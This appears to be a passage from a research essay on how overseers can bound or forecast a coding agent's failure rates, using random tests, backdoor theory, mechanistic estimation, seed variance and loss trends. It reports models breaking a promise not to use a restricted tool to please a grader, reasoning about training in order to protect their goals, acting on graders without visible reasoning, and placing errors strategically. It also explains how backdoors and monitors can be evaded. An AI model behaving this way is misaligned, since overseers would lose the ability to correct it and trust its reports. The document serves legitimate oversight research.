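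Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to safety with an invented word, "saferous". A response is saferous if it is safe and some condition E holds, or if it is dangerous and E does not hold. If E holds throughout training, every safe example is also saferous, so the company has trained its agent to be saferous just as much as to be safe. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose word "grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by making some such condition false.

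Suppose that all 100,000 coding examples use version 3 of a programming language, and the agent has learned to be safe only with version 3. If customers already use version 4 for some tasks, a random sample of real tasks will include them in the right proportion, and the testing bound covers them. If version 4 comes out after the test, the sample no longer represents the work, so a premise of the bound is false. The argument shows how much the theorem about random testing relies on the future resembling the sample, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

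One reply is to keep correcting the agent. Suppose version 4 appears in 1% of tasks, the agent does harm whenever it appears, and the company retrains after every 1,000 tasks. The agent will do about ten harmful things before the first correction. If the correction works, that is a tenth of the 100 harmful actions the limit allows. Ten such surprises would use up the limit, and if every customer switched to version 4 on the same day, the first 1,000 tasks would produce 1,000 harmful actions, ten times the limit. Repeated correction requires no assumption about which rule the agent learned, but it works only where the company can tolerate the mistakes.

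The other reply is that learners favour simple rules, and "safe" is simpler than "safe while E". If describing E takes 30 extra bits, a learner that halves a rule's weight for every extra bit gives "safe" about a billion times the weight of "safe while E". However, about a billion conditions take 30 bits to describe, so the rules that use them could together have about as much weight as "safe".

The ideal version of such a learner, called Solomonoff induction, considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how it treats a long run of zeros. If it predicts the whole sequence from the start, the probability it gives to a 1 coming next shrinks towards zero as the run grows, because few short programs switch at exactly that point. If it instead treats the next stretch as a new problem and the earlier zeros only as background information, that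 probability never falls below some fixed amount. By analogy, a long record of safe behaviour is good evidence against a switch at an arbitrary moment, but weaker evidence if the learner treats deployment as a new problem. A condition such as "nobody is checking" would also take very few bits to describe.

Simplicity also depends on the language. In a language with a basic word for "saferous", "safe" needs the longer definition. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows formally that a simplicity prior can give any particular function an arbitrarily high or low probability, depending on the universal computer that defines the prior. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. It adds that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions, which is an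 assumption about the learning problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by replacing simplicity with accessibility. A rule is accessible if a short program can produce it using all the information and languages the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can substantially outperform this ideal learner only if that predictor's code already contains information about the data. This is a strong defence of the ideal learner, but it doesn't show that gradient descent behaves like that learner.

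There is some evidence that training resolves such ties consistently. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a network that learns to separate two groups of objects that differ in both colour and shape. When the colours are swapped, the network always goes by colour, although shape fitted the training data equally well. An overseer can use regularities like this one, but a safety argument that depends on them is no longer learner-agnostic, because they are facts about the learner.

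### Where the permitted errors fall

Learning theory usually guarantees success on all but a small share ε of cases, and treats the failures as if they were scattered at random. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can still fail on 100 of a million tasks. According to the 2025 research agenda of the alignment team at UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, this might be much worse than it sounds, because in the worst case for safety the model is capable enough to choose which tasks it fails on.

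Suppose 100 of the million tasks involve a payment system, where an error costs $1 million, and an error on any other task costs $100. If 100 errors fall at random, the expected cost is about $20,000. If the agent makes all 100 on the payment tasks, the cost is $100 million. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a bound on the rate can't distinguish them.

The overall failure rate does limit failures within a larger group of tasks. If the agent fails on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks overall, it can fail on at most 1% of any group that makes up a hundredth of all tasks. The limit for a group is the overall rate divided by the group's share of tasks. For a group as small as the payment tasks, the limit is 100%, so the agent could fail on every one of them and still meet the overall bound.

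*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a related result about sampling. In its model, people and AI systems start with different beliefs about a task and exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good the outcomes are. Because their computing power is limited, they learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples. If two parties' beliefs differ by an amount ν, concentrated on a rare state, they may need about 1/ν samples before they can send the first message. Nayebi constructs cases where ν shrinks exponentially as the number of possible states grows. With 20 states, they may need about e^20, or 485 million, samples.

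Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because finite samples will miss some rare, high-loss states. The proof shows only that every sampling protocol of this type has a case where it fails. It doesn't show that a real agent would find or exploit the states that the samples miss.

Nayebi recommends that overseers concentrate on safety-critical slices, each with its own error limit, instead of trying to cover everything evenly, and this advice is sound either way. A uniform sample of 30,000 coding tasks would contain about three payment tasks. If overseers instead draw 300 payment tasks and find no failures, they can limit the failure rate on payment tasks to about 1%, or at most one expected failure in the 100 that the agent will do. A uniform sample would need 3 million tasks to include 300 payment tasks.

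This works only for slices that somebody thinks of. It also requires tests that the agent can't distinguish from real payment work, and an agent that can place its errors strategically might notice the difference.

A coding task usually has very many acceptable solutions, and a misaligned agent could pick one with a hole that can be exploited later. UK AISI's agenda includes work on "unexploitable search", a hoped-for method of making the agent choose among acceptable solutions at random. If one solution in 1,000 contains a hole, an agent that chooses freely can pick it every time, while a random choice would pick it once in 1,000 times on average. Nobody has yet worked out a general algorithm for this.

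A safety argument can also start from the assumption that the errors fall in the worst places, as in the debate safety case, where the question is how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a project. This is reassuring only if sabotage takes many errors rather than one.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

In some cases, an overseer cannot find a model's rare failures by examining its finished weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two theorems about a dishonest company that trains a model for a client.

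The first theorem covers a client who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The company can add a backdoor to any model so that no algorithm with this access can tell the altered model from the original in a practical amount of time. The second theorem covers a client who can also see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. For certain training methods, this client still can't tell the backdoored network from an honest one. Both theorems assume that standard cryptography is secure.

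Paul Christiano and colleagues studied whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. An attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and leaves the output the same on almost all others. The defender sees the function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A class of functions is defendable if some defender can do this reliably.

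With unlimited computing power, whether a class of functions can be defended depends on its VC dimension, much as learnability does. As the dimension grows, the defence works only against attackers who disturb fewer other inputs. With realistic computing power, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes large neural networks, can't be defended efficiently if secure program obfuscation exists. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether defence is sometimes strictly easier than learning.

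One could object that nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions behind these theorems, but an overseer can't count on their being false.

An overseer may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that this is possible for certain backdoors, as long as the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

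A simple pattern shows how this can work. Suppose the right answer to every input x from 0 to 100 is the remainder of 3x after division by 101, and someone has altered the model so that it answers 0 instead of 21 when x is 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 50, submits 57 and 50, and gets 70 and 49. Since the rule is linear, the answer for 7 must be the difference, 21. This fails only if one of the two submitted numbers is 7, which happens for 2 of the 101 possible random numbers. The coding agent's correct answers follow no such formula, so the method doesn't work for it, but it might work for a narrow component of a system.

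*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also narrows the threat. Many attackers can't change the training code or the weights and can only slip mislabelled examples into the data. Their backdoor works only if training teaches the model which inputs are triggers. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning the trigger rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. So these attackers can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

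Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both did no better than chance when recovering the secret was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The defender does need those labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them. They would have to come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigating an incident, and an investigation would come too late if the first incident were a catastrophe.

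The account of how each attack gets in is the useful part for an overseer. The strongest undetectable backdoor is planted by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Inspecting those numbers afterwards doesn't help, but if an auditor chose the seed and then replayed the run exactly, the company would have no opportunity to tamper with the numbers.

The testing bound still holds for a model with a backdoor, because the agent stays within its limit if the trigger appears in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. But anyone who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like, and the tasks then no longer come from the source that the overseer sampled.

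### Estimating behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center's plan to calculate failure rates from a model's weights and training record falls between the two strategies. The calculation would use facts about the particular model, which a bound that holds for any learner ignores, but it wouldn't depend on seeing the model fail, as a test or a stand-in does.

ARC calls such a calculation mechanistic if it never assumes that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Its researcher illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers. A number's score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The score is therefore +1 for 10 = 2 × 5 and −1 for 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion).

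Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 530 even cases and 470 odd ones, for a total of 60. The sampling estimate of the average is 60/1,000, or 0.06, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts from the guesses that the scores average zero and that knowing one score doesn't help predict the others. The 1,000 checked numbers then contribute 60 to the total and the others are expected to contribute zero, so the estimate is 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006.

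If the scores behave like independent coin flips, their total will typically be around √(2^30), or 32,768, in either direction, so the true average is within about 0.00003 of zero. The mechanistic estimate will be wrong by roughly that much. The sampling estimate will typically be wrong by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which is about a thousand times as much.

The mechanistic estimate would be terrible if the guesses were false. Mathematicians can prove that the average tends to zero, using fairly advanced methods. ARC's researcher notes that the independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. More precisely, the hypothesis implies that the total grows at most slightly faster than the square root, which is enough for this estimate. ARC doesn't expect a proof in every case. It argues that whenever such a guess fails, there is a reason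 that could be given to the estimator as advice.

The matching sampling principle, as stated in Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, is the general conjecture that some mechanistic procedure, given suitable advice, has an average squared error at least as low as that of random sampling for any amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the intuition that checking blindly should never be better than choosing what to check.

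That paper shows that the idea works for wide multilayer perceptrons (simple networks of stacked layers) with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network instead of running the network on particular inputs.

For a single artificial neuron, the calculation is short. Suppose the neuron adds two independent inputs, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, so the average output is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. The same distribution gives the probability that the output exceeds 6, which is about 1 in 90,000. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to find even one such output. In a deep network the neurons depend on one another,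 so the method has to track these dependencies from layer to layer, which it does only approximately.

When failures are rare, a useless method can have a lower average error than sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on almost no combination, where a guess of zero is already extremely accurate. If the coding agent does harm on 1 task in a million, always guessing zero has a squared error of 10^(−12). Testing 1,000 tasks has an average squared error of 10^(−9), which is a thousand times larger, even though the guess uses no information about the agent. Testing needs a million tasks to match the guess. An estimator for catastrophic failures therefore has to do much more than achieve a lower average error than sampling.

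Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones because training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that simple guesses miss. Their structure could also be hidden. If secure obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe, someone could scramble a program so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case, for much the same reason that some backdoors are undetectable. ARC proposes to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

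AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shows why a training record might be enough. It learned by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. Together they form a short, complete description of the network, but getting the weights from that description means running all of training again. ARC hopes to find descriptions that are somewhat longer but much faster to use.

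Most of the programme doesn't exist yet. Its researcher lists four necessary parts and an optional fifth:

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a model's weights | Beat sampling on wide random networks |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as customers' requests | Well-defined questions, but very little work so far |
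| A precise definition of the behaviour to reward | The part the researcher considers most neglected |
| Detection of results that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls handling trained networks in general "clearly essential" for practical use.

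Even if all the parts worked, the result would be an estimate and not a bound. It would rest on guesses about independence that nobody had proved for that model, and an overseer would need evidence of how often such estimates are badly wrong.

### What would settle the dispute

There isn't much dispute about a coding agent whose mistakes do little harm and whose tasks arrive steadily, because random testing and regular correction can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 without any theory of the learner. The disagreement is about agents that could do irreversible harm, or that might behave differently once conditions change.

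Experiments could settle part of this question. Researchers could train many models on data in which some condition always holds, then change the condition and count how many become dangerous. If it took elaborate effort to produce even one such "safe until" model, overseers would have grounds for a premise about simplicity. If ordinary training regularly produced them, a bound would need continued correction or a check on every output.

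UK AISI proposes having a red team train misaligned goals into a model, then checking how much survives an alignment method applied by people who don't know what the red team did. A similar contest could test the worry about strategically placed errors. The red team would train an agent to do as much damage as possible while staying within its overall error limit, and the overseer would choose which slices to test without knowing the agent's targets. The damage the overseer missed would show how far targeted testing can be trusted.

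ARC's position needs a demonstration on a trained network. Researchers could plant a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, give the estimator the weights and the training record but no example of the failure, and check whether its estimate of the failure rate is roughly right. Its estimates for clean networks would also have to be close to zero, since an estimator that predicted failures in every network could pass the first test. ARC's researcher says that good toy examples of finding structure would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

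ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that when a circuit has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, there is a short explanation of it that a fast algorithm can check. A proof would support the hope that rare, dangerous behaviour always leaves a recognisable structure. A counterexample would mean that some models have dangerous properties with no explanation short enough to check. An overseer would then have to rely on limiting what those models can do.

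## What happens when the simulation is wrong

An overseer who finds the bounds too loose will probably want a prediction about the particular agent. Such a prediction relies on many more assumptions than a bound does, and researchers have recently found several ways those assumptions can be wrong.

### Small differences between training runs

Suppose the company repeats the coding agent's training on a different chip, and rounding makes one weight differ by 10^−7 after the first step. If every step enlarged the difference by 1%, it would reach 0.002 after 1,000 steps and 1 after about 1,620. If every step shrank it by 1%, it would never matter. Whether the repeated run can substitute for the original therefore depends on whether training enlarges or shrinks small differences.

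Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and changed one of them very slightly. They then finished training both copies with the same data in the same order and no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

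Two networks can have different weights and still be much the same, so *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also measures the loss barrier between them. It blends the two sets of weights in various proportions and checks whether the loss rises above that of the original networks. If each network has a loss of 2.0 and a half-and-half blend has a loss of 2.7, the barrier is at least 0.7. The paper reports a substantial barrier after an early change of size 10^−7, and the two networks also gave different answers on many inputs.

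Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the copies, such as a steady 1% a step, but didn't find it. An auditor therefore can't watch two runs for 100 steps and use the growth rate to calculate how far apart they will end up.

The coding agent starts from an existing model, which helps because pretrained networks in the same experiments were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable. So the company would have to measure the stability of its own fine-tuning. That stability also affects whether the company can meet MAGIC's smoothness condition.

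### What the random seed changes

Runs that reach different solutions can still perform alike on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to an existing set of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, so that each size has ten random seeds. Training went similarly for most seeds, with a few outliers. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained Olmo 3 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on different chips with different software. Their model matched the original on held-out measures.

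The remaining variation is hard to remove. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072. If the variances from these two sources added, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Either source alone apparently produces most of the variation, so a company that holds only one of them constant gains little.

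A spread of 0.008 is small for a forecast of average loss. But it is 16 times the increase in the earlier example, where a serious mistake on one token in 10,000 added 0.0005 to the loss.

Behavior on rare cases may also vary more between training runs than average behavior does. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones. A small stand-in model could therefore exaggerate the differences between seeds, while a comparison on common text could hide them.

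*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a control experiment in which fine-tuning runs differed only in their seed. The data, settings, number of steps and benchmark were the same, and the model always chose its most probable token. Results varied between runs by roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

Suppose the coding agent's score has a usual standard error of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation between seeds of 2 points. The total standard deviation is then √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 points, for a single run and 3.2 points for the difference between single runs of two recipes. The company would need a difference of about 6.2 points to be 95% confident that one recipe was better. If it ignored the variation between seeds, it would accept a difference of 2.8 points.

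Testing the frozen agent avoids this problem because the result applies only to that agent. Seeds matter when the company tests an agent from one training run and deploys an agent from another.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

A stand-in's whole training recipe can also differ from the agent's. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that reinforcement learning had made one model more reward-seeking. In December, an attempt to reproduce the result on another model failed.

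Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its developers behave identically when the grader and developers agree. To tell these motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewards a certain behaviour and that another authority wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour.

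The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. They needed two copies because documents about a behaviour can change how often a model shows it, regardless of what it believes about its grader.

They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

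| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the two authorities disagreed about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, the gap changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

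*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes how the researchers tested the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly favoured the intended authority in all three. A version that Redwood Research separately trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points on one style choice, against 33 for the unmodified model.

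vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 during a training course in AI safety. Ai2 has published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, so outsiders can make the comparison. The effect did not appear.

Several differences could explain this. OpenAI probably gave o3 much more reinforcement learning, with a different mix of tasks. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Ai2 trains Olmo on pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning begins. Olmo may be less able to work out what a grader rewards. Or the invented documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less, in which case the method would find no gap even in a reward-seeker. The two results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

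An overseer who used Olmo 3 as a stand-in for o3 might have predicted no growth in reward-seeking. That prediction would have been wrong by 62 points on the promise test, where the gap grew from 16 to 78. A company with a recipe like Olmo's could make the opposite mistake and spend a lot of money guarding against a problem it doesn't have.

Models also differ in which stage of training matters most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. If the company relied on this result for an agent that learned like o3, it would inspect the wrong stage.

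### Removing the wrong cause

A simulation can correctly predict an unwanted trait but get its cause wrong. The company then discovers the mistake only when it tries to remove the trait. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind reported that filtering out training examples that looked bad often failed to remove traits from a version of Gemini.

*Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*, a summary of Google DeepMind's post, mentions seven hypotheses, including ordinary generalisation from the examples left after filtering, subliminal learning, and persona selection. With persona selection, if the data suggest a certain character, the model might adopt it along with habits that none of the remaining examples show.

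A filter could remove every visibly bad example and still have little effect. Suppose 1,000 of the coding agent's 100,000 examples visibly encourage carelessness with passwords, and each pushes the agent towards carelessness by one unit. Each of the other 99,000 pushes it by 0.05 units, through some feature of style that no reader would object to. The total push is 5,950 units, and deleting the 1,000 visible examples removes only 17% of it.

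The cause is also hard to identify because, in Engels and Nanda's experiments, replacing the answers to some prompts removed two traits that remained when those prompts were deleted. The new answers may have taught the model what to do instead, while deletion left it to generalise from the remaining data. If so, the original answers were not the main cause, even though replacing them solved the problem. MAGIC could correctly predict the effect of deleting the prompts without showing the company that replacing the answers would work.

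Tracing a trait to its source sometimes works. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used Olmo's open training data to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and test targeted fixes that preserved the broader capability gains from training. Testing a fix protects the developer because a fix based on a wrong theory of the cause will usually leave the trait in place.

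Bounds based on privacy or voting don't require anyone to know the cause, but they would not help with the careless agent, because nearly all of its records contribute to its carelessness.

### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026, gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

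At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A forecast that extended the old line in February would have been badly wrong by November, despite being based on more than three years of data.

The break doesn't by itself refute the formulas that predict loss from a model's size and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute instead of dates. If OpenAI suddenly began to use much more compute, a formula based on compute might have predicted the fall correctly even though a trend line fitted to dates did not.

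gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes something like this. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and used computing power it already had. The timing fits public statements by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, but gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely true.

The measurement may also partly explain the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the set of unseen code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 1,000 spread over 1,000 tokens, an average of 1.0. If a new tokenizer divides it into 900 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the average rises to 1.11. An uncorrected change like this in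 2024 would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later break look sharper. Still, Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact.

Other measures departed from their trends at different times. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but one index, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, continued along a single straight line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in 2026, when the loss departed from its trend but two broad capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is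 that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens.

The choice of measure determines whether the forecaster sees a break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

Random tests bound harm without relying on any trend, so their bound still holds after the break. The low-stakes argument is less safe because its ρ, the most that one decision can change the outcome, depends partly on what the agent can do with its access. A company that worked out ρ for last year's agent would have to work it out again for a much more capable one.

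### Models that reason about their training

The errors so far would arise even if the model were unaware that it was in training. OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some of these cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway.

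In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed the same kind of reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the tasks didn't mention training. In their examples, the model appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to keep those goals.

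A model that deliberately withholds a behaviour during training would make most simulations less reliable. The replicator equation predicts how a behaviour will spread, based on how often the model shows it and how well it scores. If the model withholds the behaviour, the forecaster measures a share near zero and predicts that it will stay there. A smaller model used as a stand-in might not reason about training at all, so its runs would not reveal the problem. Exact replay of the training would still work, but it would only confirm that the recorded training produced the recorded weights.

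It also threatens some premises of the bounds:

- The debate safety case needs evidence that the models aren't holding back good strategies. A model that considers what training will reinforce has the ability it would need to hold them back.
- The low-stakes argument assumes that training corrects the agent after a mistake, and that the agent can't corrupt that process before the correction arrives. An agent that chooses what to show its trainers may leave them with nothing to correct.
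- Random testing assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Reasoning about training doesn't make this false, but a model that can do it may also be able to reason about tests.
- Privacy limits the effect of each record, whoever wrote it. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so it could influence so many records that the bound would exclude nothing.

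Two results still hold when the simulation is wrong. Hedge's regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one that a scheming candidate helped cause, as long as the company scores the losses correctly. A sound verifier rejects a false proof regardless of how the model produced it.

Researchers found these cases by reading the models' reasoning, a method that may not always work. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the models took such actions without the explicit reasoning. A monitor that looks only for a model that has decided it is in a test could also miss cases. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, and a model can do this without deciding whether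 it is in training, a test or real use.

### How each strategy fails

The table compares the main arguments an overseer might use for the coding agent. The figures for simulations are examples, not limits.

| Argument | How it fails | Who would notice | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests of the finished agent | The work changes, or the agent recognises tests | Customers, if they can see the harm | Up to every task |
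| Repeated correction | One action does irreversible harm, or reviewers give wrong scores | Everyone, but too late, or possibly nobody | Whatever the agent's access allows |
| Privacy or voting | More records are bad than the bound covers | Possibly nobody | The bound no longer excludes anything |
| A proof for each answer | The specification leaves out a kind of harm | Whoever suffers the harm | Every answer of that kind |
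| A stand-in | It differs from the agent in a way that matters | Testers, if they repeat the test on the agent | 62 points, if Olmo 3 had stood in for o3 |
| A forecast from hidden states | Training changes more than the average of the data suggests | Testers, once training ends | A forecast of 22% and a result of 98%, for the model that learned to favour Reagan |
| A trend | The developer's methods or compute change | The developer, when it measures the next model | Five years of expected change in nine months |

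The bounds fail less often than the simulations if the overseer has chosen the premises well, but their failures can be just as large. Even a slightly false premise can matter a lot when the limit is tight. Suppose tests put the coding agent's harm rate at 1 in 10,000, but 1 task in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests didn't cover. If the agent does harm on all of those, the company would have about 1,100 harmful actions in a million tasks when it expected at most 100.

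The overseer can also detect a failed bound by counting harmful actions in the first 10,000 tasks. An agent at the permitted limit should cause about one. An alarm that goes off at five would sound 0.4% of the time for that agent and 97% of the time for one with ten times the permitted rate. This works only if someone recognises the harm and the company can withstand the first few cases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. An assurance based on the earlier tests would have failed because the tests didn't represent the work. People noticed the failures because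 they were using the model under supervision, and the proof behind a testing bound would not have revealed them.

Errors that make a model look good are the most dangerous for either strategy. A reward-seeking model will be honest in a test if it predicts that the grader rewards honesty. The result will agree with both the bound and an optimistic forecast, so nobody will have a reason to investigate further.

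### The case for forecasts that improve

People who favour simulation can reply that a forecast, unlike a proof, improves with use. After each training run, the company can compare the forecast with the result, see which kinds of failure it missed, and correct the simulation. Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark makes this comparison for misalignment and measures how far the forecasts still are from being accurate. Nobody regularly checks a proof's premises, such as "reviewers score every decision correctly", against results, so a company could rely on a false one for years.

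Apollo Research has verified trait selection decomposition, its framework for measuring why traits spread, in several reinforcement learning pipelines, which gives this reply some support. If the framework explains why o3 became more of a reward-seeker, researchers could apply the same measurements to Olmo 3 and check whether they predict its lack of change. The results for the two models, which together look like a failure of simulation, could then be used to test a better simulation.

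The reply is strong for common failures, since the company soon collects enough cases to learn from, but much weaker for rare ones. If a forecaster estimates that a recipe produces a catastrophic agent once in 1,000 runs, confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 clean training runs. A good record is also weak evidence about what happens after a trend breaks. For example, a straight-line forecast of OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2025 would have scored well until February 2026.

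Choosing a recipe by its forecast also favors recipes whose forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose the company forecasts the harm rates of 100 equally good recipes and picks the one with the lowest forecast. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen recipe will on average look better than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations of the forecast error. To detect this bias, the company would have to score the forecasts for the recipes it chose, because an average over all 100 would hide it.

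### Tests that would settle the question

The disagreement is partly about how quickly a simulation loses accuracy as it diverges from the real run, which developers can measure. They could fine-tune ten copies of an agent with different seeds and give each 100,000 tasks. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, each copy would take about ten harmful actions, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third. If the ten rates were close, one run could reasonably stand in for another. If one copy had fifty times the rate of the others, developers would have to test every agent they deployed.

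Explaining the reward-seeking results requires experiments that vary one factor at a time. Researchers could train a version of Olmo 3 to cheat and check whether its grader gap rises, as it did for gpt-oss-120b. If it rose, the original failure to find an effect would be good evidence that Olmo's ordinary training did not produce one. They could then continue Olmo's reinforcement learning for much longer, with and without the earlier preference training, and measure the gap at each checkpoint.

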